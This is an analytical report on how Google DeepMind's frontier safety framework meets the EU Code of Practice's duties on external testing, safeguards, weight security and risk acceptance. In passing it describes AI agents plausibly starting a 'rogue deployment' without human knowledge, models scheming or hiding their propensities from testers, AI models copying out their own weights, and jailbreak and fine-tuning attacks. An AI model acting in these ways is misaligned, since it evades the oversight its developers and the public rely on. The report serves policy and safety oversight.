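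Google's promise to involve outsiders where "required" is a weak basis for a commitment to external testing, though Google could argue that it includes the tests required by Appendix 3.5 of the Code. The sentence containing this promise concerns advice on Google's general approach, and commenting on a policy is different from evaluating a model. Google DeepMind used the same words in version 3.0, so the April 2026 revision left this part as vague as before, even though it rewrote much of the risk process.

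Google could add a firm promise of external testing for each specified risk, subject to the Code's two exceptions. This would reveal little confidential information, because the promise could leave out the evaluators' names and all details of the tests.

### Who has tested Gemini

Google has used outside testers since well before the Code. For Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, it gave external groups several weeks of access through a chat interface and an API, and let them turn the safety filters down or off. The time looks reasonable by the Code's later standards, but the access was more limited because the groups could not inspect the model's internals. Turning off the filters also doesn't undo the model's training to refuse, so it may still have refused some requests that a version with minimal safeguards would have answered.

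The groups regularly presented their work to Google's teams and received feedback on what to try next. This feedback can help testers fix mistakes, and it does not in itself give Google control over the testing. But if Google could steer a group away from a promising line of attack, the group's conclusions would be less independent than they appeared.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before the Code, shows what can happen without a fixed duty. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a Google spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the UK or US government institutes had tested the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute. The first model card, published a week later, did not mention external testing. An update on 28 April referred to "third party external testers" without identifying them,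 according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI.

British lawmakers later complained about the lack of detail on external evaluations. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google confirmed that its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other third parties, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google gave this answer only in late August, nearly five months after the question was raised, and did not make clear whether AISI had tested the model before its first release or what it had found.

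AISI is a government body, so it should meet the Code's definition of independence fairly easily. The unnamed testers are harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found half a page on external evaluations in the Gemini 2.5 model card. For OpenAI, the same review cited a named evaluator, METR, which had tested for autonomy and skill at AI research. At least one company was therefore able to name a tester despite confidentiality.

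Similar complaints followed Gemini 3. A commenter on the blog thezvi credited Google with publishing safety results at launch this time, but asked why it had not named the external testing institutions. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, records that Google mentioned "external raters" who look for faults in the Gemini app, but did not name them. Their findings can be useful, but looking for general faults in a consumer app is not the specialist evaluation that Appendix 3.5 requires.

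The seven external experts who worked through CBRN scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think are a borderline case. They had relevant knowledge and did not work for Google, but Google organised the evaluation and drew the conclusions. An independent evaluator in the Code's sense runs its own tests and reaches its own conclusions.

### METR's access to internal models

The best-documented outside assessment involving Google covered models used inside the company. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether such agents might deliberately cause harm within the companies that built them.

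METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. The finding covers the four companies together, so it does not show how Google's agents compared with the others.

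METR had good access in the study by the Code's standards. It could read the models' chains of thought, according to its posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The assessment window was about as long as the Code's 20 business days, although METR had to divide its attention among four companies.

METR's freedom to publish was more limited. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in public. That gave Google some influence over the published evidence, but METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore trust the public version more than one with unexplained cuts.

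The study covers part of what the Code means by loss of control, and Google could use its results in a later assessment. But it does not replace the tests in Appendix 3.5, because METR studied the use of agents inside companies rather than whether a particular Gemini model was safe to release. A model that Google finished training in the summer would need its own external tests, unless the earlier findings were still appropriate to it.

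### Tests that Google cannot see

In August 2026, Google announced a way to test a company's AI model without showing the company the test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial on a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. Previously, either the evaluator had to share its questions or the company had to share the model's weights.

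In the trial, the model answered the questions inside a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud. Cryptographic checks let both sides verify that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. Google says that contracts and "zero-logging" rules, under which it keeps no record of the prompts, had already protected external tests. With the new method, evaluators need to take less of this protection on trust.

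This fits the Code's rule against storing or analysing evaluators' data very well, and Google named its partners. But the announcement gives no financial terms, so readers can't tell from it whether each partner is independent. The trial also used a small model and fixed sets of questions, whereas much of the work in testing for cyber offence or loss of control is giving the model tools, watching it fail and improving the set-up. The Code expects the provider to supply engineering support, which would be harder for Google's engineers to give if they couldn't see the test.

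Google also works with AISI on research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership that includes simulating real-world tasks to study AI's effects on the economy. Such research may improve future tests, but it does not commit either side to testing the next Gemini model.

### External testing of Gemini 4 Argon

In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind treats outside testing as a regular part of the assessment. The report has a general section on "Independent External Safety Testing", with subsections on CBRN, cyber attacks and manipulation. Work with other third parties has its own section, which helpfully separates independent testers from outsiders who assist Google in other ways.

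Each of the three domain sections is about a page long. That leaves room for the evaluators' names, their main findings and a few words on access, but not for the methods and raw results a reader would need to check the work. Readers depend on the evaluators to publish those in their own reports.

The report's structure departs from the Code's on loss of control. Neither the part on the CCLs and the stealth TCL nor the holistic assessment of loss of control risks has a section headed external testing. Outside work could still have informed those parts, and METR's study shows that Google will let outsiders examine this risk. But Appendix 3.5 applies to all four specified risks, and a provider's own view arguably most needs checking on loss of control, because Google's level depends on whether the testers can "rule out" a danger.

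Google itself describes its external evaluators as "independent" in a heading. Whether an evaluator meets the Code's definition of independence depends on its funding and contract.

### Whether the duty should be fixed

One practical reason for flexibility is that evaluators are scarce. Few organisations combine knowledge of biological weapons or model deception with experience of testing frontier models, and several companies may want the same ones at once, as METR's four-company study illustrates. If every release needed external tests for four risks, providers might settle for hurried work by less qualified testers. A weak external test could do harm by giving false reassurance.

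Security is a more serious concern, because each evaluator with access to an unreleased model without safeguards gives attackers another possible route to it. The evaluator's own material can also be dangerous, particularly weapons questions that a government would not want to share with a company.

The Code already allows for both problems. A provider that searches early and finds no external evaluator may proceed without one, and evaluators must have adequate information security. The provider must take suitable security measures when it gives testers deeper access, and it can host the tests on its own premises. Double-blind testing could reduce the risk further for some benchmarks. These problems are reasons to plan external testing carefully, but they don't justify letting Google keep the choice of whether to do it at all.

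The argument for a fixed duty is that self-assessment is weak. Google chooses the tests and the alert thresholds, interprets the results and gains commercially from a release. Even honest staff may overlook a flaw in an argument they helped to build. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the bias and conflicting incentives that arise when developers write their own safety cases. It reports on a review of DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The review found substantive new concerns that affected how far anyone could rely on the argument when making decisions.

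That evidence comes from a single case, in which outsiders reviewed an argument rather than tested a model. But they found important problems in DeepMind's own work on one of the hardest risks to assess. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments also supports using external evaluators, since a company has little incentive to publish such a finding about itself.

External evaluators have incentives too, and one that hopes for early access to the next model may soften its criticism. A short external test can also miss a danger, just as an internal one can. Independence rules and freedom to publish reduce the pressure to soften criticism, and adequate time makes missed dangers less likely. A discretionary arrangement makes both problems worse, because the company can see its own results before deciding whether to invite outsiders and whom to invite. The Code's fixed duty, with its exceptions,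 is therefore the better rule, and Google's recent practice suggests that the company could meet much of it.

### Verdicts on external evaluation

Google does not appear to have published application criteria for evaluators under Measure 3.5, or a promise not to retaliate against them. Its framework lists bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults, among its possible safeguards, but a bounty does not by itself give outsiders access to the model's chain of thought or to a version with fewer safeguards.

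| Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| External tests for each specified risk before release | Met in practice only for CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation; for loss of control, METR's study of internal agents is only a partial substitute |
| Use evaluators who are independent of Google | Met in practice only where a public body such as AISI did the testing; not shown in public for evaluators Google has not named |
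| Give evaluators adequate access and time | Met in practice only, most clearly in METR's study |
| Leave evaluators' test data alone without permission | Met in practice only, through zero-logging rules and the double-blind trial |
| Free access after release, including to the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | Not shown in public |
| Publish criteria for choosing those evaluators | Not shown in public |
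| No retaliation, and a limit on delaying publication | Not shown in public |

### A checklist for the next Gemini report

1. **Risks.** Look for an external test of CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control. If one is missing, check whether Google relies on the exception for similarly safe models or on a failed search.
2. **Names.** See whether Google identifies the evaluators. The Code does not require it to do so in public, but outsiders can't check the independence of an anonymous tester.
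3. **Independence.** Find out who paid for the work, whether Google or an associated company funds the evaluator in other ways, and who wrote the conclusions.
4. **Timing.** Compare the dates of the tests with the release date, and the version tested with the one released.
5. **Access.** Check whether the evaluators had the chain of thought and a version trained to refuse as little as possible. Switching off filters may not be enough.
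6. **Time.** Treat anything under 20 business days as needing an explanation, such as a simple test or one the evaluator had already built.
7. **Findings.** Look for specific results, any disagreement with Google's own tests, and what Google changed in response. "External testers raised no major concerns" is too vague to use.
8. **Publication.** Search for the evaluator's own report, and for a statement on whether Google removed anything that affected its conclusions.
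9. **After release.** Look for a public page where new evaluators can apply, with selection criteria, a promise not to retaliate and a limit of 30 business days on delaying publication.

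## Setting safeguards and security for each level

Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's text, a signatory's Framework must describe in advance, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations it would need once a model reaches each tier. The Code's safety mitigations correspond to what Google calls deployment mitigations. Google recommends a level of security for every CCL and explains why, but for safety it describes how it will choose safeguards without committing to any in advance.

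### A process in place of a list of safeguards

Google DeepMind follows the same procedure for every model that reaches a CCL or TCL. Staff first develop safeguards aimed at the dangerous capability. For misuse, these may include training the model to refuse, monitoring, account moderation, finding and patching jailbreaks, user verification and bug bounties. For ML R&D and misalignment, they may include limiting the model's affordances, auditing it and training it to behave as intended. Staff then test the safeguards and improve them before the governance body's review. Google may revise them later in response to incidents.

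Google argues that safeguards depend on the capability and need repeated adjustment. It also says it can't always anticipate what a future model will need, so it may choose specific mitigations only when a model reaches the level.

A process is arguably enough. Measure 1.1 requires only a high-level description, and Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, gives examples rather than a fixed list. If Google had promised in April 2026 to use a particular jailbreak filter, it might have had to keep using that filter after attackers learned to bypass it.

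The Code's duty concerns which mitigations each tier needs, but Google lists the same options for all its misuse levels. User verification, for example, could help with CBRN risk by separating a vaccine laboratory from an anonymous stranger. It would do less against manipulation, because the person misusing the model might be a political consultant with a real name and company. Google's framework does not specify whether Google would use verification in either case. The only fixed difference between a CBRN TCL and a CBRN CCL is the safety case, which is an argument about safeguards rather than a safeguard.

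Choosing safeguards late also exposes the choice to the same release pressure that setting tiers in advance is meant to avoid.

Describing only a process for choosing safeguards therefore does not satisfy this part of Measure 1.1, but a few lines on the safeguards for each level probably would. Google could state, for instance, that a model at the CBRN CCL will always have monitoring, account enforcement and measures to block dangerous answers, the protections it added to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025. It could leave the technical methods open.

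Google's rivals have had similar trouble. In a 2025 comparison of frameworks, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's contained only illustrative safeguards. Anthropic's standard for its third safety level required specific elements, including red-teaming (simulated attacks), rapid remediation and monitoring, although the institute noted that these were high-level outcomes without measurable protocols. Measure 1.1 requires roughly as much detail as Anthropic's standard provides.

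### Testing safeguards under attack

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the provider releases the model. It mentions jailbreaks and also fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests.

Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test its safeguards against such attacks with at least state-of-the-art techniques. The provider must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The amount of testing depends on how much the decision to accept the risk relies on the safeguards.

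The following invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a provider will accept the risk of a dangerous model only if fewer than 1 in 100 serious attempts get past its safeguards. Testers make 50 independent attempts and all of them fail. This looks reassuring, but statistically the true success rate could still be about 6 percent. When every attempt fails, a rule of thumb gives the highest success rate consistent with the results at 95 percent confidence:

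highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of attempts

The provider would need about 300 failed attempts to support its claim. Even 300 would be optimistic, because real attackers share successful jailbreaks instead of each starting from scratch. If the model were too weak to cause serious harm without safeguards, 50 attempts would be plenty.

Google's framework fits this part of the Code fairly well. It commits Google to testing the robustness of safeguards for any model at a CCL or TCL, and gives automated evaluations and red-teaming as examples. It doesn't require these tests for models that haven't reached any of these levels, but the decision to accept those models doesn't depend on safeguards, so omitting the tests is consistent with Appendix 3.3 as long as the capability tests are right.

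Google's text mentions jailbreaks, but its main omission is fine-tuning attacks. These matter most if customers can train a model themselves or download its weights. Monitoring and account moderation also don't work on a downloaded model, because it doesn't run on Google's servers. A high refusal rate on Google's own service would therefore be poor evidence that releasing the weights was safe.

In practice, Google has gone beyond the general wording. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on adversarial robustness for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological harm. Google also staged access to the model by offering it first to vetted cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Staged access is one of the methods Measure 5.1 suggests.

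### RAND's attackers and security levels

Safeguards on a model's use achieve little if someone steals the weights, because a thief can run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals. Google relies on a scale for protection against theft from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a company's weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level (SL) for each. For example, a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack.

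*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting research ideas (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also contains the definitions of the attacker classes.

| Attacker class | Typical operation | Security level | Google's use of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | None |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Baseline for Level 2+, which Google recommends for its CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs |
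| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | SL3 | ML R&D acceleration CCL |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and state support, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | ML R&D automation CCL |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | None |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere, such as strong passwords and prompt software updates. At SL3, staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security and has an elite outside team test the system by attacking it. SL4 adds isolated storage for the weights and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

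RAND calls these lists benchmarks and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google quotes this warning and adopts only the goals and principles behind each level. So when Google refers to SL3, it identifies the attackers it wants to stop but does not promise to use every measure on RAND's list.

### Level 2+ and the Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to set a Security Goal that states which attackers its security must withstand. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The European Commission's glossary describes the non-state outsiders as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

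This is almost exactly RAND's OC3 class, apart from the currency. RAND also includes insiders in OC3, whereas the Code lists them in a separate, broader category that also covers accidental leaks and AI models that copy out their own weights. The minimum Security Goal is therefore very close to the aim of SL3.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that earlier versions of Google's framework recommended only SL2 for the misuse CCLs. That was clearly too low for the Code, because RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Google was still recommending SL2 in September 2025, two months after the Code came out.

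Version 3.1 raised the recommendation to Security Level 2+, a level that is not on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", and the Code requires protection against the same two groups. Its examples include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks, red-teaming that simulates advanced attackers, and 24-hour incident response. The GovAI reviewer welcomed the change as especially valuable against insider threats.

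Google designed Level 2+ with well-resourced attackers in mind, but its explanation for the CBRN level makes it less clear how much protection Level 2+ provides. Google says that the people a model would help most with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of OC3 groups. This seems to be partly why it stopped short of SL3.

The justification assumes that the thief and the eventual weapon-maker are the same people. But a criminal group could steal the weights to sell them, or leak them after a failed blackmail attempt. A small terrorist group could then use a model it could never have stolen itself. According to RAND, running a model once you have the weights takes little more than knowledge of its architecture and enough computing power to generate each answer. Google itself warns that a leak of such a model could be highly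 damaging. The Code avoids this mistake by requiring protection against OC3-type attackers regardless of who would gain most from the model.

Level 2+ satisfies Measure 6.1, which only requires a Security Goal to name the right attackers. But Measure 6.2 requires mitigations that meet the goal, so the missing SL3 measures matter here. Google's level 3 adds protection against unilateral access, for example by requiring a second person's approval before anyone can reach the weights. The description of Level 2+ does not include this protection. A trusted senior researcher who had passed a background check might therefore face fewer obstacles at Level 2+ than at level 3, although the Code requires protection against insiders for both models. Google may already require such approval, but its framework does not establish that.

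The cyber level raises a separate problem because Level 2+ is aimed at non-state groups and insiders. Measure 6.1 requires the security goal to include other expected attackers too, taking account of what the models can do. A state that wants the weights seems to fit that description, since Google accepts that a model able to help greatly with cyber attacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors".

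Google argues that security above its recommended level would probably slow innovation too much to be justified, because automated cyber defence and adaptation by society could limit the harm from a stolen model. This argument has some force under the Code, because the aim of Commitment 6 is to make the risk acceptable rather than to prevent every theft. But defenders need time to adapt, and hospitals and small utilities often update their systems slowly. Google would need to show that the harm during that period was acceptable before leaving state attackers out of its security goal.

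For ML R&D, Google's goals are more demanding than the Code's minimum. Google recommends level 3 for acceleration because a thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, but no higher because the thief would get only the weights, without the workflows around them. For automation it recommends level 4, which is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups, and accepts that this may be costly.

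### What Google mentions from Appendix 4

Appendix 4 lists 25 security objectives in five groups and gives specific measures for each. A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. Version 3.1 describes some of these measures as things Google does and mentions others only as examples of what a level may include.

| Group in Appendix 4 | Mentioned in version 3.1 | Not mentioned |
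|---|---|---|
| General security | Identity and access management | Email filtering, rules on removable media, regular software updates |
| Protection of unreleased weights | The general aim of preventing theft; isolated weights and stronger data centre security as options at level 4 | A register of all copies, alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encryption, confidential computing |
| Hardened access to the weights | Hardened interfaces and access restrictions; protection against unilateral access as an option at level 3 | Six-monthly checks of who has access, security reviews of interface code, limits on output rate |
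| Insider threats | Background checks; as options at Level 2+, checks of training data for tampering and sandboxes for untrusted inputs | Staff training on insider threats, sandboxes around the models themselves |
| Security assurance | Penetration testing; as options at Level 2+, advanced red-teaming and incident response around the clock | Independent outside security reviews, integrity tests of staff, secure channels for outsiders to report security problems |

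Google lists bug bounties among its deployment safeguards, but the Code also requires them for security flaws in public-facing systems. Rewarding people who find new jailbreaks addresses a different risk from rewarding people who find ways into the company's network.

Most of the gaps in the table are weak evidence against Google. Google runs a large cloud business, so it almost certainly filters its email, updates its software and encrypts important files. Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description, so a public framework need not list every such practice. Several of the missing basics also appear in RAND's benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but Google adopts only RAND's goals, so it cannot rely on those benchmarks to fill the gaps in its text.

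The omissions that matter more concern the weights directly. A limit on output rate is a good example because it can make theft much slower. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and an interface can send out no more than 1 megabyte per second. Both figures are invented, though RAND says frontier models do reach terabytes. Copying the weights through that interface would take about 23 days:

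time to copy = size of the weights ÷ highest output rate

The limit would give security staff more than three weeks to notice a theft that might otherwise take minutes over a fast connection. If Google said that it uses such limits, outsiders could better judge Level 2+ without attackers learning the exact settings.

The table also shows how little version 3.1 covers physical infrastructure, which Article 55 and Commitment 6 both require providers to protect. Stronger data centre security appears only as a possible measure at level 4. Google's ordinary data centre security may well meet the Code's requirements, but the framework doesn't describe it.

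### Recommendations that Google can lower

Google describes its security levels as recommendations for the whole frontier AI field. A model can pass Google's acceptance process without reaching the recommended level if Google judges the existing security adequate. Google may also adjust a recommendation if the model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

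Under the Code's narrower exception, Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since nobody gains much by stealing a model when a better one is free. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities count, so it is unclear whether the exception covers a model that is worse overall but better at hacking.

Google's exception also covers rivals that keep their weights private. Suppose a competitor sells access to a model as capable as Gemini but protects its weights only to SL2. The competitor can still monitor users and block dangerous requests, so anyone who wanted the model without those controls would have to steal it. Google's exception could nevertheless allow Google to lower its own security to SL2, whereas the Code would still require protection against insiders and OC3-type outsiders.

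The two texts directly conflict here, and redaction cannot explain it. The conflict arises only when Google goes below Level 2+ for a model that the Code covers. If Google lowered the automation level from 4 to 3, for example, it would still roughly match the Code's minimum Security Goal. Google also says its actual security may commonly exceed its recommendations, so it may never use this permission. It could remove the conflict by making Level 2+ a minimum for every model that is not exempt under the Code.

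The Code's security duties end when a provider makes a model's weights public, but the provider must first find the risk acceptable.

### Security before a model reaches a CCL

Google's recommended security levels apply only once a model has reached a CCL. The two TCLs have no recommended level, and for a model at the stealth TCL, Google need only judge its security adequate. The Code requires a Security Goal for every covered model that is not exempt, including one that reaches no dangerous capability level.

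The Code lets a signatory introduce its security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. This helps Google, since a half-trained model does not need the same protection as a finished one. But the Code ties these stages to how capabilities grow throughout development, while Google's levels depend on the result of an assessment that may not happen until shortly before release.

Google could not undo a theft during that interval. If a model finished training in March and Google discovered in May that it had reached the CBRN CCL, stronger security would not recover weights copied in April. RAND reports at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. But Google applies mitigations "where appropriate" before models reach its levels, and its common infrastructure protects all its models, so the gap may be small in practice. Alert thresholds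 could also prompt Google to improve security for later models in advance.

Higher security levels need much earlier preparation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need level 4 or 5 protection for their research ideas to start planning slow items now, such as secure buildings and supply chain checks, even though full implementation could be years away. Weights are easier to protect than ideas because a company can keep them in a few places, but level 4 security for weights also needs special hardware and isolated storage. If Google began this work only after a model could automate a research team, the protection would probably arrive too late.

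### Waiting for the rest of the industry

Google says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole frontier AI field applies them, and stresses this most for level 4. The concern is reasonable, because if three companies have equally dangerous models and only one improves its security, a determined attacker can try the other two. The company that acted would pay for the protection and might slow its research, with little benefit to society.

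How much society gains depends on whether thieves switch targets. Suppose each of the three companies has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent of each other. The chance of at least one theft is about 27 percent:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 27 percent

If Google reduced its own chance of theft to 1 percent and the other two companies did nothing, the total would fall to about 20 percent, which is a worthwhile improvement. But if every thief who failed at Google succeeded elsewhere, there would be almost no improvement. These figures are invented, and the truth probably lies between the two cases, because a state agency may choose the easiest target, while a disgruntled Google employee can steal only from Google.

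The argument for waiting is therefore weakest for insiders, one of the two groups that every Security Goal must cover. The Code also weakens it for outside attackers, because other signatories have accepted the same minimum, and Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity even from providers that did not sign. Google's argument still has some force for level 4, which exceeds the Code's minimum and which companies outside the EU market might ignore. That is a good reason to seek international agreement on security against states, but not to make protection against insiders and criminal groups depend on what competitors do.

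### Verdicts on safeguards and security

| Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Describe the security needed at each tier | Met in the text for CCLs; not shown in public for TCLs |
| Describe the safety mitigations needed at each tier | Not shown in public, since Google publishes a process and a list of options |
| Put in place safeguards suited to the risk | Met in the text for models at a CCL or TCL, although Google does not name the safeguards in advance |
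| Test safeguards under attack | Met in the text as a general duty for models at a CCL or TCL; met in practice only for specific tests of cyber, chemical and biological safeguards; not shown in public for fine-tuning attacks |
| Set a Security Goal covering insiders and non-state attackers | Met in the text for models at a CCL; not shown in public for other covered models |
| Include other expected attackers in the goal | Met in the text for ML R&D automation; not shown in public for states interested in cyber models |
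| Implement the measures in Appendix 4 or equivalents | Met in the text for background checks, access restrictions and penetration testing; not shown in public for most others |
| Maintain the required security until the weights are public or deleted | Not shown in public; Google's permission to match rivals' weaker security conflicts with the Code |

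## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Once a provider has tested a model and added safeguards, it must decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. In Google's framework, the tests for this decision depend on which capability levels the model has reached. Commitment 4 of the Code lets the provider choose how much risk to accept, but the provider must state and justify its criteria in advance and must not proceed with a model that fails them.

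### Google's four branches

Google DeepMind sorts models into four groups, each with its own tests.

| Result of testing | Test for deployment mitigations | When that test applies | Test for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CCL or TCL reached | None | Never | None |
| Misuse CCL or TCL reached | The remaining risk of harm is acceptable | External deployment | Security reaches any recommended level or is otherwise adequate |
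| ML R&D CCL reached | The remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment | Security reaches the recommended level or is otherwise adequate |
| Stealth TCL reached | The remaining risk of significant harm is acceptable, or the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would create a material risk | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment | Security is adequate |

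For misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have misused similar models. For ML R&D and stealth, it looks at the model's propensities and leaves other companies' models out of the test for deployment mitigations.

The rule for models below every Critical Capability Level is the clearest. It is a criterion with a stated reason, and it is sound as long as the levels and tests are sound.

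For models that have reached a capability level, the rule is circular because it counts the remaining risk as acceptable if mitigations have brought it to "an acceptable level", which Google does not define. The glossary describes the levels as acceptable "as determined by the T/CCLs as relevant". Google may mean that a model with safeguards should pose no more risk than a model just below the CCL would pose without them. That standard would be usable if Google stated it explicitly.

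Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment in an earlier version, because the misalignment levels were only exploratory. Version 3.1 filled this gap by adding a rule for the stealth TCL.

### What the Code requires of the decision

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's text requires a provider to describe how it will use its tiers to decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The provider must also justify why using the tiers this way keeps those risks acceptable, and apply them with a safety margin.

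Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue developing the model, put it on the market or use it only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the provider must add mitigations and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw it from the market.

The Code requires Google to say what risk it would accept and why, but sets no maximum itself. CSET explains that fixing these criteria in advance stops providers from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. A common maximum would have been hard to set. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as acceptable, and Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable standard for its deployment safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent.

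Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers also have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification, so even that duty leaves them a lot of room. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But if a provider's only criterion is that the risk must be "acceptable", the office has little to check the decision against.

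Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective, and that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The Code allows subjective judgement, since it accepts risk estimates in words. Its own proportionality principle matches a provider's effort to the size of the risk. Google also considers the effect on innovation, so it might accept a risk from a very valuable product that it would reject from a minor one.

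Google firmly commits to releasing a model only after its governance body accepts the remaining risk, but it says much less about what happens if that body does not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advised Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". Version 3.1 contains no promise to pause development and does not mention withdrawing a released model whose risk turns out to be too high. Google says only that it may update its assessments and mitigations.

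Measure 1.1 also requires the provider's Framework to describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, and by what process. Google describes no such process.

### What a safety case adds

When a model reaches a CCL, Google must add a safety case to its residual risk assessment, using the evidence about its safeguards to argue that the severe risks are acceptable. Google's governance body reviews the argument before deployment, and again if Google makes material changes.

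A safety case lets a reviewer check each step of the argument. Suppose the safety case for a model with strong hacking skills makes three claims: attackers rarely get past the safeguards, monitoring soon catches those who do, and the weights are secure against theft. If the reviewer notices that the testers tried jailbreaks only in English, the first claim loses much of its support, and so does the conclusion. The same flaw would be easier to miss in a long list of test scores.

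Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common kinds of argument in safety cases: that the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that capability (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). A model at a misuse CCL has the dangerous capability, so its safety case has to rely mainly on control.

Google does not require a safety case at a TCL. This is a weakness for the stealth TCL in particular, because Google may accept that risk on the ground that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. This alignment argument needs a careful written case more than any other, because it is hard to support when a model that can evade oversight may also be able to hide its propensities from testers.

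The Code requires a detailed justification for accepting the risks of every model that needs a Model Report, including models that reach none of Google's Critical Capability Levels, though it never uses the term "safety case".

### Comparing a model with its rivals

Google may consider other public models when it judges misuse risk. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This added risk is called marginal risk.

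The argument has some merit. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking the request on Gemini may protect nobody, and strict safeguards inconvenience honest users such as security researchers. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" rather than just offering a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

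In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept marginal risk as a generally sensible idea but criticise using competitors' models as the baseline. They argue that lowering safeguards to a rival's level leaves misuse risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

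An invented example shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a rival's model, and 400 succeed. Google releases an equally capable model that blocks 90 percent of attempts. If every attacker stays with the rival, the release adds no successful attempts. But suppose 200 more attempts come from people who use Google's products and had never heard of the rival's model:

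added successes = new attempts × share that gets past the safeguards

Google's release would then add 20 successes. If Google had relaxed its safeguards to the rival's standard, it would have added 80.

Another objection is that every developer can reason this way. If each company measures itself against the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them. Standards can also slip gradually. If five companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5 percent, every increase looks minor, but the total rises by about 28 percent. Williams and colleagues write that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

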